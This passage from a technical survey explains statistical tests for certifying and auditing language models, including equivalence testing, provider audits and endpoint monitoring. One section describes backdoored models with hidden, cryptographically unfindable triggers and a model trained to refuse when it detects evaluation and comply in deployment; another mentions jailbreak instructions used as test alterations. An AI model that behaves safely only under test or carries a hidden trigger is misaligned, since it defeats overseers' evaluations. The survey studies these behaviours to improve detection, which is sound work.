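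Batu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Part of their tester estimates the square root of the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))², which is the exact-match MMD. The number of samples needed to estimate it to a fixed error doesn't depend on N, but two distributions with no outcome in common can be as little as about 1/√N apart on this measure. To certify closeness in total variation distance, the tester therefore needs an error that shrinks as N grows, so the number of samples depends on N again.

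Users would not be harmed if a model lost a random half of its possible wordings, so a developer may not need a certificate that rules out this change. If the developer can describe the harmful replies in advance, a test using the verdict kernel detects a rise in their rate, however many wordings they have. Testing total variation distance would remove the need for that description, but for long replies it would take more samples than anyone could feasibly collect.

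### What the model's probabilities add

The exponential cost applies to testers who see only finished replies. A developer comparing two of its own models can also read the probability each model gives to every next token, and multiply these to get P(y) and Q(y) for any reply y. The total variation distance is then an ordinary average over replies drawn from P:

distance = average of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)).

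Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 184 replies are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The number of possible replies no longer affects how many samples are needed.

Price and colleagues count the queries needed, where each query returns information about the next token after a chosen piece of text. Suppose replies have L tokens, with at most K possible tokens at each position. If each query returns the next-token probabilities, they show that about L/θ² queries are enough to estimate the distance to within θ, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If each query returns only one sampled token, about L²K/θ² queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With L = 50, K = 20 and θ = 0.1, these formulas give 5,000 and 5 million queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

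In practice the probabilities are slightly noisy. Price and colleagues found that a served model could return different probabilities for the same text depending on which other requests it was processing. Averaging repeated queries let them separate this noise from a real difference between two ways of running a model.

A developer can therefore feasibly certify its own models in total variation distance. But few updates would pass, because this distance counts every change of wording. Suppose that at each position the update has a 1% chance of using a token that the approved version never uses there, and otherwise behaves like the approved version. After 50 tokens the distance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The certificate is better suited to showing that a compressed copy behaves like the original than to showing that a retrained model is still safe.

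### Triggers that the test rarely contains

All these guarantees assume that prompts come from the tested distribution π, but after release, users choose the prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

Srivastava considers a model that is unsafe only on a hidden set of trigger inputs. They make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share λ of the inputs in deployment. On every other input, the unsafe model's outputs have exactly the same distribution as those of a safe model. A tester who draws n inputs from π meets no trigger with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and then has no evidence about which of the two models is under test. Srivastava shows that any estimate of the risk in deployment must, for at least one of the two models, have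 an expected error of at least

(λL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ,

where L is the rise in the harmful rate when a trigger is present.

Suppose triggers make up one test input in 10,000 but 20% of deployment inputs, and the model is always harmful on triggers and never otherwise. With 1,000 test inputs, the lower bound on the tester's error is 4.5 percentage points. This bound is cautious, because a tester who has seen no trigger can do little better than guess 10%, halfway between the possible harm rates of 0% and 20%, and will be wrong by 10 points either way.

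The key quantity is nε, the expected number of triggers in the test. When nε is at most 1/6, the error bound is at least 5λL/24, about a fifth of the harm at stake. The tester misses every trigger 37% of the time when nε is 1, and about 5% of the time when nε is 3, as the rule of three implies.

Testers can also choose each input based on earlier replies, as people do when trying to make a model misbehave. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so no strategy has more than an nε chance of finding one in n attempts. The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − nε), which is at least 7εL/32 when nε is at most 1/8. But these triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is only 0.002 percentage points, which is little cause for concern.

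Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in deployment but infeasible to find by searching. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns the second string into the first. Someone with the function's key can build any number of these inputs, but a tester without it has a negligible chance of finding one in any practical number of attempts. The proof assumes that functions of this kind exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute the function, since anyone who could would be able to pick the second string and calculate the first. The result describes a deliberately planted backdoor, and Srivastava says the constructions don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

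The paper is a single-author preprint, and at least one of its extensions contains a mistake. That extension covers triggers that change the output only partly. Its formula for testers who choose their inputs falls to zero when the change is complete, where it should match the main bound. The result for randomly drawn inputs doesn't depend on this extension.

A developer can still apply a certificate from test prompts to deployment by bounding how much the two sets of prompts differ. If no prompt is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test, the harmful rate in deployment is at most W times the rate in the test. For example, if 2,995 test replies with none harmful give an upper limit of 0.1% for the test, a W of 5 raises the limit to 0.5% for deployment. But the developer can't learn W from the test, and no finite W exists if users send any prompt that the test distribution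 π leaves out.

### Models that behave differently under test

More test prompts help detect a rare trigger because they raise nε, but they don't help if the model misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. If every test prompt carries some sign of being a test, and the model behaves safely whenever it detects that sign, ε is zero and no number of test prompts will reveal the unsafe behaviour.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this into a theorem. The theorem assumes that the test covers only some of the possible conversations, that the model can respond to cues that a test is under way, and that two possible models behave identically in the tested conversations and differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can distinguish the two models. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion.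 The theorem is useful mainly for showing what a developer would have to rule out.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In testing, guardrails always mark the bridge, while in deployment they are present half the time. One agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails, and another takes a risky shortcut when it finds few of them. Over 100,000 runs each, the two agents failed at these rates:

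| | Testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that depends on the guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Fisher's exact test finds no difference between the agents in testing. With this much data, an equivalence test would certify the second agent as no worse than the first, within a margin of 0.02 percentage points. The certificate would be correct for layouts with guardrails but would give no warning about layouts without them.

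Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to output a refusal label when its instructions described an evaluation and a compliance label when they described deployment. About 1,500 training examples were enough. On new user prompts with the original instructions, the model chose the intended label every time.

The switch usually failed when the instructions were paraphrased. The model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials. Santos-Grueiro interprets the 84-percentage-point drop as a measure of how little a test reveals about the policy behind the behaviour. But about four-fifths of the failed outputs contained no valid label, and under paraphrased deployment instructions the model produced the compliance label once in 1,440 attempts. The experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently under test, but it gives no reason to think that a switch learned this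 way would work with the varied wording of real use.

Research on whether models can recognise tests provides less artificial evidence. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues found language models can tell evaluation from deployment well above chance, even after the researchers removed explicit markers. The theorem assumes this ability, but having it does not mean that a model misbehaves outside tests.

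A model's rate of harmful behaviour can't differ much between tests and real use if the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose the best possible detector, shown an equal mix of test and deployment conversations, is right 52% of the time. The total variation distance between the two kinds of input is then 2 × 0.52 − 1, or 4%. The setting can affect the model's behaviour only through the inputs it receives, so its harmful rates in the two settings differ by at most 4 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro derives a related bound from the amount of information the inputs carry about the setting.

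To use this bound, a developer has to show that no detector does better than 52%. Failing to build a better detector doesn't prove this, just as failing to reject equality doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. The developer is therefore making an equivalence claim about prompts, and the birthday argument applies to prompts too because they are long pieces of text.

### Looking inside the model and testing on real traffic

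Two models that reply identically under test may still compute their replies differently, so Santos-Grueiro argues that testers should record internal activations as well as outputs. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on these activations, might show that a model represents whether it is under evaluation. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can give robust guarantees.

The second Santos-Grueiro paper describes an attempt to remove the information instead. Further training penalises the model whenever a probe can read the evaluation cue from a chosen layer. In experiments, the method could stop models from flattering particular users, writing insecure code after a trigger, or leaking memorised data, without a measurable loss of usefulness, but its effects differed between models. In the insecure-code experiment, the bad behaviour stopped even though the probe could still read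 the cue. In some runs, the bad behaviour returned when the researchers increased the penalty. Even when the probe can't read the cue, the model may still store it in another layer or in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester needs when a probe can detect the trigger. Under the formula, a tester whose probe is 90% accurate on both trigger and ordinary inputs needs about 1.5 million inputs from deployment, and as many from the test distribution, to estimate the harmful rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. But a tester with inputs from deployment could get the same precision by running the model on about 18,400 independent ones and counting the harmful replies, assuming a reliable judge. Much of the benefit in this result therefore comes from having deployment inputs. A developer also can't measure a probe's accuracy on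 a hidden trigger without examples of that trigger.

Testing on deployment traffic avoids both the wrong mix of prompts and the cues that reveal a test. A developer could release the update to a small share of users, draw a random sample of their conversations and have a judge score the replies as they stand. The model has no test to recognise, because the developer chooses the conversations afterwards. However, the users in the trial bear the risk, and the certificate covers only the traffic of that period. A sample of 18,400 conversations also has only a 17% chance of containing a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

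## Power against known changes to a language model

The limits in the previous section are worst cases, and many real changes to a model are easier to detect. Researchers can measure how much easier by altering a model, testing the altered version many times and counting how often the test rejects. Because they know the model has changed, they can count every pass as a miss.

### Compression, watermarks and fine-tuning

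Gao and colleagues ran simulations of this kind before they applied their test to commercial services. Each simulation used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a short Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. They drew 250 replies from the original model and 250 from the altered one, an average of ten per prompt from each model, and cut each reply off at 50 tokens. They tested for equality at the 5% level with the Hamming kernel.

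Most of the alterations were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The original models used 32 bits per weight, and the quantised versions used 16, 8 or 4. Another alteration added a *watermark*, a slight bias in the choice of words that lets software recognise the text.

The test's median power was 77.4%. A developer might conclude that the test catches about three changes in four, but the results varied widely between models. This table shows how often each version passed:

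| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 7% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 38% | 0% | 92% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 11% | 70% | 96% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 57% | 88% | 94% | 94% |

A pass is evidence against a particular alteration only if the altered model passes much less often than the unaltered one. The unaltered Llama-3 8B is about 14 times as likely to pass as its 4-bit version, so a pass would be fairly good evidence that nobody had compressed the model to 4 bits. For the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, the two pass rates are 92% and 95%, so a pass is almost no evidence against 8-bit compression. For Gemma-2 9B, a pass would not rule out either 4-bit or 8-bit compression.

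The test had the least power against the 16-bit versions, and its power rose only slowly with more replies. Other tests that Gao and colleagues tried could reach full power against these versions with enough data. The researchers infer that the 16-bit and 32-bit versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture well.

A version that passes on Wikipedia extracts can still be worse at other tasks. On 20 coding problems, Llama-3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 67% with 32-bit weights, 53% with 8-bit weights and 39% with 16-bit weights. It is odd that the 16-bit version did worst, because its weights are closer to the originals than the 8-bit ones. Gao and colleagues generated their samples with a mix of two software libraries, so precision may not be the only cause. The Wikipedia test would usually have passed the 8-bit version despite its noticeably lower coding accuracy.

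The choice of prompts also affected power. In another experiment, the test detected 8-bit compression every time with 25 French extracts but only 11% of the time with 25 English ones.

Outside auditors often receive plain text instead of tokens, so Gao and colleagues also compared replies character by character. For Llama-3 8B, this lowered power from 100% to 62% for the watermark, from 93% to 38% for 4-bit compression and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit compression. Collecting five times as many replies raised power to at least 96% for all three changes.

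Even when it compared outputs character by character, the test always detected a swap between models from different families. It was less reliable within the Llama family. It detected the replacement of Llama-3.1 70B with Llama-3.1 8B only 53% of the time, although the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. Passing the test would therefore have been weak evidence that the larger model was still running.

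Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the examples, the test had more than 50% power, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts. The test also detected changes in temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, 97–100% of the time. An equality test this powerful would flag most routine updates, whether or not they made the model less safe.

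The exact-match kernel did far worse, although its test, unlike the Hamming test, is consistent. It flagged the watermarked and compressed versions only 4–5% of the time on the Wikipedia extracts in all five languages.

The figures Gao and colleagues call MMD are squared distances, which affects any margin derived from these experiments. They put the squared distance between Llama-3 8B and another model, OLMo 7B, at 0.04, so the MMD as defined earlier is 0.2. A developer who means to allow an MMD of 0.05 but compares that number with their statistic would count the two models as equivalent. The correct threshold for the squared distance is 0.0025.

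### Checking after every batch

A fixed sample of 250 replies is wasteful if the first 50 already show a large change. But a tester who tests repeatedly and stops at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm. Running an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches gives a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. A program bets that the two models behave differently, and its winnings measure the evidence that they do:

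1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Send a batch of prompts to both models and score each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. For each prompt, multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score). A small neural network learns the function φ from earlier batches.
4. Reject the hypothesis that the models behave the same if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.
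5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and take another batch.

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, φ has the same average for both, so the expected multiplier is 1. This holds for any φ the program chooses before seeing the batch. By *Ville's inequality*, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check it at any time without raising the type I error.

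Suppose 2% of the old model's replies are toxic and 10% of the new model's are, and the two models fail independently. Let φ be −0.4 for a toxic reply and 0 for any other. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when only the new model's reply is toxic and by 0.6 when only the old model's is. It typically grows by about 2.4% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 126 prompts.

### What the tolerance does

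Most updates change a model's scores slightly, so Richter and colleagues add a tolerance ε. Their distance D is the largest difference in the average of φ across all permitted networks, so it resembles MMD. For each prompt, the test also divides the wealth by exp(ε). If D is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the 5% guarantee still holds.

The null hypothesis is that the models are close, so this is a robust test of the kind described earlier. Failing to reject it can mean only that the tester stopped too soon. In the toxicity example with no tolerance, the wealth can't reach 20 until at least nine prompts have produced toxic output from the new model only. A tester who stopped after 50 prompts would therefore pass the new model more than nine times in ten, although its toxicity rate is five times as high.

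With a positive tolerance, the test may fail to detect a change larger than the tolerance, even with unlimited data. If φ can take values only between −0.4 and 0.4, the distance in the toxicity example is 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.064. Suppose the tester sets ε = 0.05. The best possible bet makes the wealth grow by about 3.1% per prompt, but the tolerance shrinks it by 4.9%. The wealth therefore tends towards zero, and the test will probably never reject. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any distance above ε, but their proof assumes that the learned bets increase the wealth faster than the tolerance reduces it, which no bet does in this example.

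Betting can support certification if the bets are against the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe. Suppose a specification limits harmful replies to 1%. The developer starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.005 for each harmless reply and by 0.505 for each harmful one, and certifies the model if the wealth reaches 20. If the true harmful rate is 1% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the chance of ever certifying the model is at most 5%. With no harmful replies, certification takes 601 replies, about twice the 299 needed with a fixed sample size, and each harmful reply adds about 137. The developer can check the result after every reply and continue after a bad start, but cannot discard the data and begin again.

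### Toxicity and translation

In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each along the way. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama-3 8B in almost 80% of runs. More heavily altered versions needed fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs of 4,000 prompts. There were only 24 such runs, so this means at most one false alarm, and the test's mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment is.

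They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and all five versions became more toxic. The worst version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model that someone else had trained to refuse less. With 4,000 prompts per run, the test flagged all five versions every time at low tolerances. Detection fell as the tolerance increased, until every version passed.

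One of the low tolerances, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama-3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. Setting a tolerance this way gives it a concrete meaning but assumes that the change in settings was acceptable. If a higher temperature makes a model more toxic, such a tolerance allows an updated model to be more toxic too.

For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0072, the estimated distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama-3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. The test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Translation improved, with the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rising from 0.17 to 0.30. But as with MMD, a rejection doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse.

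The choice of score also limits what the test can find. A toxicity score can't detect that a model has begun to give wrong doses in a polite tone. Richter and colleagues say they did not design the test to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

### Ranking each reply against the original model

A dishonest provider might use a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise a test because it repeats the same prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for these cases that sends each prompt to the provider only once. It requires a trusted copy of the original model, which the auditor runs locally:

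1. Send 100 varied prompts to the provider and collect one reply to each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score every reply by how far down the original model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to come.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the trusted replies that score below the provider's reply, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the resulting 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

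If the provider runs the original model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Too many shares near 1 would mean the provider's replies contain unusually improbable words.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used an altered model for anything from none to all of the requests. They report each test's power averaged over all these rates. For comparison, they ran an MMD test on the same number of provider replies, with ten replies to each of ten prompts:

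| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Gemma-2 9B | 39% | 21% |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% |
| 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 64% | 63% |
| 8-bit Gemma-2 9B | 5% | 4% |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 5% | 9% |
| 8-bit Llama-3.2 3B | 13% | 16% |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 86–90% | 75–82% |

An average power of 89% could come from a test that always detects a change affecting more than 11% of requests and never detects a smaller one. A test that rejects at random 5% of the time would average 5%, so neither test gave an auditor much information about the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

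The hidden jailbreak instructions, which tell a model to ignore its safety training, were the easiest of these changes to detect. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmful answers or ordinary instructions.

The rank test has an advantage, but it needs 10,000 replies from the trusted copy for every 100 from the provider. Zhu and colleagues chose their score partly by checking how well it separated the original models from versions with compression or jailbreak instructions, the same kinds of change they later tested, so the score might work less well on other changes.

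Because the test pools the shares from all the prompts, it can miss changes that cancel out across prompts. Suppose an update's replies always rank in the upper half for half of the prompts and in the lower half for the rest. If the shares are evenly spread within each half, the pooled shares are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the test does not detect the change. An update that became less predictable on medical questions and more predictable on everything else could pass this way.

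Results for Mistral 7B show that a test's power in one study is a poor guide to its power in another. Gao and colleagues compared 250 replies from the original model with 250 from a 4-bit version, character by character, and detected the change 44% of the time. Zhu and colleagues applied the same kernel to the same model with only 100 provider replies. Their MMD test's power averaged 50% across all substitution rates, so it was presumably higher when every reply came from the 4-bit version. Zhu and colleagues also used different prompts, shorter replies and a lower temperature, which reduces random variation. A developer therefore needs to specify all of these details when looking up the MMD test's power against 4-bit compression.

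A model's output distribution can differ between two deployments even when nobody has altered the model. Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor, and the MMD test rejected equality in 8–14% of 500 trials. They treated any rejection rate below 50% as no significant difference, but a test with a 5% false-positive rate would rarely reject identical distributions in as many as 14% of 500 trials.

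### Allowing for honest differences

A provider can run the claimed model and still choose its own temperature, penalise repeated words or add default instructions. *API-TAIL*, a 2026 preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, treats such choices as legitimate. Its null hypothesis is that the provider runs the claimed model under some honest configuration, and the auditor approximates the set of such configurations with a list of 16 to 19.

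The test scores each reply by how much more improbable its words are under the claimed model than that model's typical output, measured in standard deviations. It then picks the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, which removes shifts that affect every reply. Finally, it counts the replies that still score above three standard deviations. The auditor simulates this count for every honest configuration and sets a threshold that each configuration's count would exceed at most 5% of the time.

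To measure power, the researchers mixed replies from a substitute model into replies from the claimed model, Qwen3.8-27B. These are some of the detection rates:

| Substitute and type of reply | 5% replaced, 200 replies | 10% replaced, 200 replies | 25% replaced, 200 replies | 10% replaced, 400 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from a third party, short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from a third party, long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
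| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, long | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and type of reply, the median power was 99% with 200 replies and 10% replaced. The median is a poor guide to the case in the third row, where the detection rate was zero. A pass there gives no evidence about whether a provider uses that substitute for a tenth of its requests. If both services really ran the same version of Qwen3.6-27B, the way a provider serves a substitute can determine whether the test detects it.

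The researchers also adapted the rank test and the MMD test to the same list of honest configurations. With 200 short replies and 10% replaced by the main substitute, neither test ever detected the change. In a separate check, the MMD test was given ten replies per prompt, as in Gao and colleagues' work, and still detected nothing with up to 25% replaced. The researchers had designed a competing test, but the result makes sense. The MMD test easily detects a change of temperature, so its threshold must be raised a lot before honest providers pass. Replacing 10% of the replies also produces only a hundredth of the squared distance that replacing all of them would.

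Counting surprising replies avoids that dilution, but it can miss a dangerous change within a long reply. Suppose an update changes one dose in a 400-token page of medical advice, and the approved model would have given the new number a probability of 1 in 1,000. This adds about 6.9 to the reply's total surprise, measured as the negative natural log of the probability. If each token's surprise has a variance of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 20. The wrong dose raises the score by only about a third of a standard deviation, so a typical reply would stay well below the three-standard-deviation threshold.

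### Changes that nobody tried

Experiments like these measure power well for the changes they include. A provider worried about 4-bit compression of Llama-3 8B can repeat the simulation with its own prompts and settings, then treat a pass as evidence that the model hasn't been compressed that way. This doesn't extend to other changes. For example, high power against a watermark, which affects word choices throughout a reply, is no evidence of power against an update that changes the model's answer to one dangerous question.

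The earlier limit on every two-sample test applies to rare changes. With 250 replies, any test at the 5% level will detect a change confined to 0.1% of replies at most 30% of the time. A test can therefore have a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarks and still miss most changes this rare.

None of these four studies includes an equivalence test, so none shows how often such a test would certify a language model outside the margin. The mixtures used to simulate dishonest providers would suit that experiment, because researchers can use them to place a model exactly at the margin. For example, the MMD between Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B is about 0.2 in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If a quarter of the replies to each prompt come from OLMo and the rest from Llama, the mixture has an MMD of about 0.05 from Llama. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 should certify this mixture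 at most 5% of the time. Liu and Gandy did much the same with images of digits. With 1,000 repetitions instead of their 100, researchers could estimate an error rate near 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

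## Audits of models served by outside providers

An auditor of a commercial service sees only the test result and, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, doesn't know whether the model has changed. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, and any of them could compress, watermark or misconfigure it without telling customers.

### The 2024 audit of Llama services

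In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints across nine companies and four Llama models. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model.

The reference was the weights Meta had published. Providers commonly run such weights at 16 bits instead of 32, and the researchers accepted either. Their null hypothesis was therefore *composite*, stating that the endpoint's output distribution matches either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. They tested each endpoint against both versions and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below α = 0.01. If the provider runs one of the two versions, the test against that version rejects at most 1% of the time, so the combined rule does too.

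Each test compared 200 to 250 replies character by character. The prompts for the 70B models were Wikipedia extracts. Gao and colleagues also gave the 8B models coding problems and general instructions, and divided α by three to allow for the extra tests. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if the average rejection rate was at least half. At the most expensive endpoint, an audit with one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93.

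Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. In the paper's overall results, Amazon's Llama-3 70B fails with a rejection rate of 58% and Replicate's passes with 48%, but the main table shows Amazon's passing and Replicate's failing, which also gives a total of 11. For endpoints this close to the cut-off, the verdict probably depends on which replies the auditor happens to draw.

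### The 20 endpoints that passed

The audit's rules protect honest providers but reduce its statistical power. For the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens had already cut the detection rate from 79% to 30% in the earlier simulations. With the composite null and α = 0.01, the rate on Wikipedia extracts fell to 7%. With all three sets of prompts and the stricter α, it was zero.

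Gao and colleagues ran their own altered copies through the same procedure, which gives a scale for reading the passes:

| Average rejection rate | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermarked | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| Unaltered, 32-bit | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| *Endpoints that passed* | *7* | *3* | *6* | *4* |

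Requiring half the tests to reject further lowers the chance of a flag. If the ten tests are independent, a copy that each test rejects 12% of the time would get five or more rejections in fewer than 1% of audits. The requirement also makes false alarms very unlikely, so failing this audit is strong evidence of a difference.

For all 20 endpoints, a pass is good evidence against the kind of 4-bit compression the researchers tried. For the ten 70B endpoints, it is also evidence against the 8-bit compression they tried, though this evidence is weaker for Replicate's endpoint, which nearly failed. For the ten 8B endpoints, a pass provides almost no evidence about 8-bit compression.

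Together AI had disclosed that it quantised its models, yet all four of its endpoints passed, with rejection rates of at most 9%. Its compression may have been gentler than the copies in the table, or the test may have missed it. (Liang, one of the study's authors, co-founded Together AI. The paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

### How far apart, rather than whether

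The audit also estimated distances, which give a customer more information than the verdicts. The squared distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the 32-bit weights was 0.03, which is an MMD of about 0.17. Llama-3 8B is about as far from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Perplexity's replies were also less varied. Three sample continuations of one extract about a book all had the same publisher and year. A lower temperature would have this effect, but the audit could not identify the cause.

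A large distance does not always mean a worse service. On the coding problems, the 32-bit Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% and the Fireworks version solved 68%, even though the test rejected the Fireworks version every time. Groq's version solved 26% and Perplexity's solved 6%. Across pairs of versions, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

An audit of 250 replies is far too small to certify a model from these estimates. Even if the estimated distance were zero, the finite-sample upper limit on the MMD would be at least 0.24, more than the distance between Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B.

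### Watching a service for months

An audit covers only the days on which the auditor collected replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check services every hour. The auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. About 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return them. Checking hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

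They followed 189 endpoints from ten providers in this way for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the average log probabilities in adjacent windows of 24 queries. They flagged a change only if the difference was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes were in open-weight models. Two of the 37 also appeared on a paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate changes is probably a little lower.

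Nobody outside the companies knows what happened in these cases. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change looks trivial. The probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because of a tokeniser update.

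The method flagged no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which it tracked for a combined 6.9 years. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate, this result is compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 28 months. This limit applies only to changes large enough to cross a deliberately high threshold.

In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for log probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next and more likely than any other, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which one it outputs at temperature zero. They easily found such prompts on most of the 131 endpoints they tested, which came from 34 providers. The test's sensitivity makes it good at detecting changes, but a rejection implies very little about the size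 of the change.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that continuously applies an energy-distance test. The monitor, run by the company Project VAIL, sends 800 short requests every few hours, turns the replies into embeddings and compares them with a baseline using a permutation test. It accumulates evidence over time and sets a new baseline after each alarm. In November 2025 it tracked several companies serving Kimi-K2. It raised no alarms for Moonshot, which made the model, but raised one at nearly every check of DeepInfra.

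In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail. This time the company explained that it had moved the model to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, since the outputs had changed, but Parasail did not mention any change to the model.

### Identical weights, different outputs

Moving a model to other hardware can change its outputs because the new hardware may add numbers in a different order, and computers round the result of each addition. On a computer that keeps four digits, adding 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

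A language model performs billions of such additions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the order of these additions depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other users' requests the server is handling at that moment. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies.

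An honest provider can therefore fail an equality test repeatedly without changing anything. Suppose a provider sends requests to one group of machines at some hours and to another group at others. Its output distribution over a week is stable, but each check samples only one hour, so a sensitive test keeps finding differences. This could explain a record like DeepInfra's. Leshin and colleagues warn that such randomness makes it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

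### Deciding which differences to accept

One remedy is to compare the provider's model with a set of accepted deployments instead of a single reference distribution. Gao and colleagues accept two precisions, and API-TAIL accepts a longer list of honest configurations. Karvonen and colleagues tested what happens as the set grows. Their method replays a provider's reply on a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, so that the copy can predict nearly every token. A token scores zero if it matches the copy's choice. Otherwise, its score measures how strongly the copy preferred its own choice.

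They collected scores from deployments of the same weights on different processors and software to learn how much scores vary among honest providers. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest deployment on the HuggingFace software had an average score of 0.06, and a 4-bit version on the usual software had 0.05. Any limit on this average that accepted the honest deployment would also have accepted the 4-bit version.

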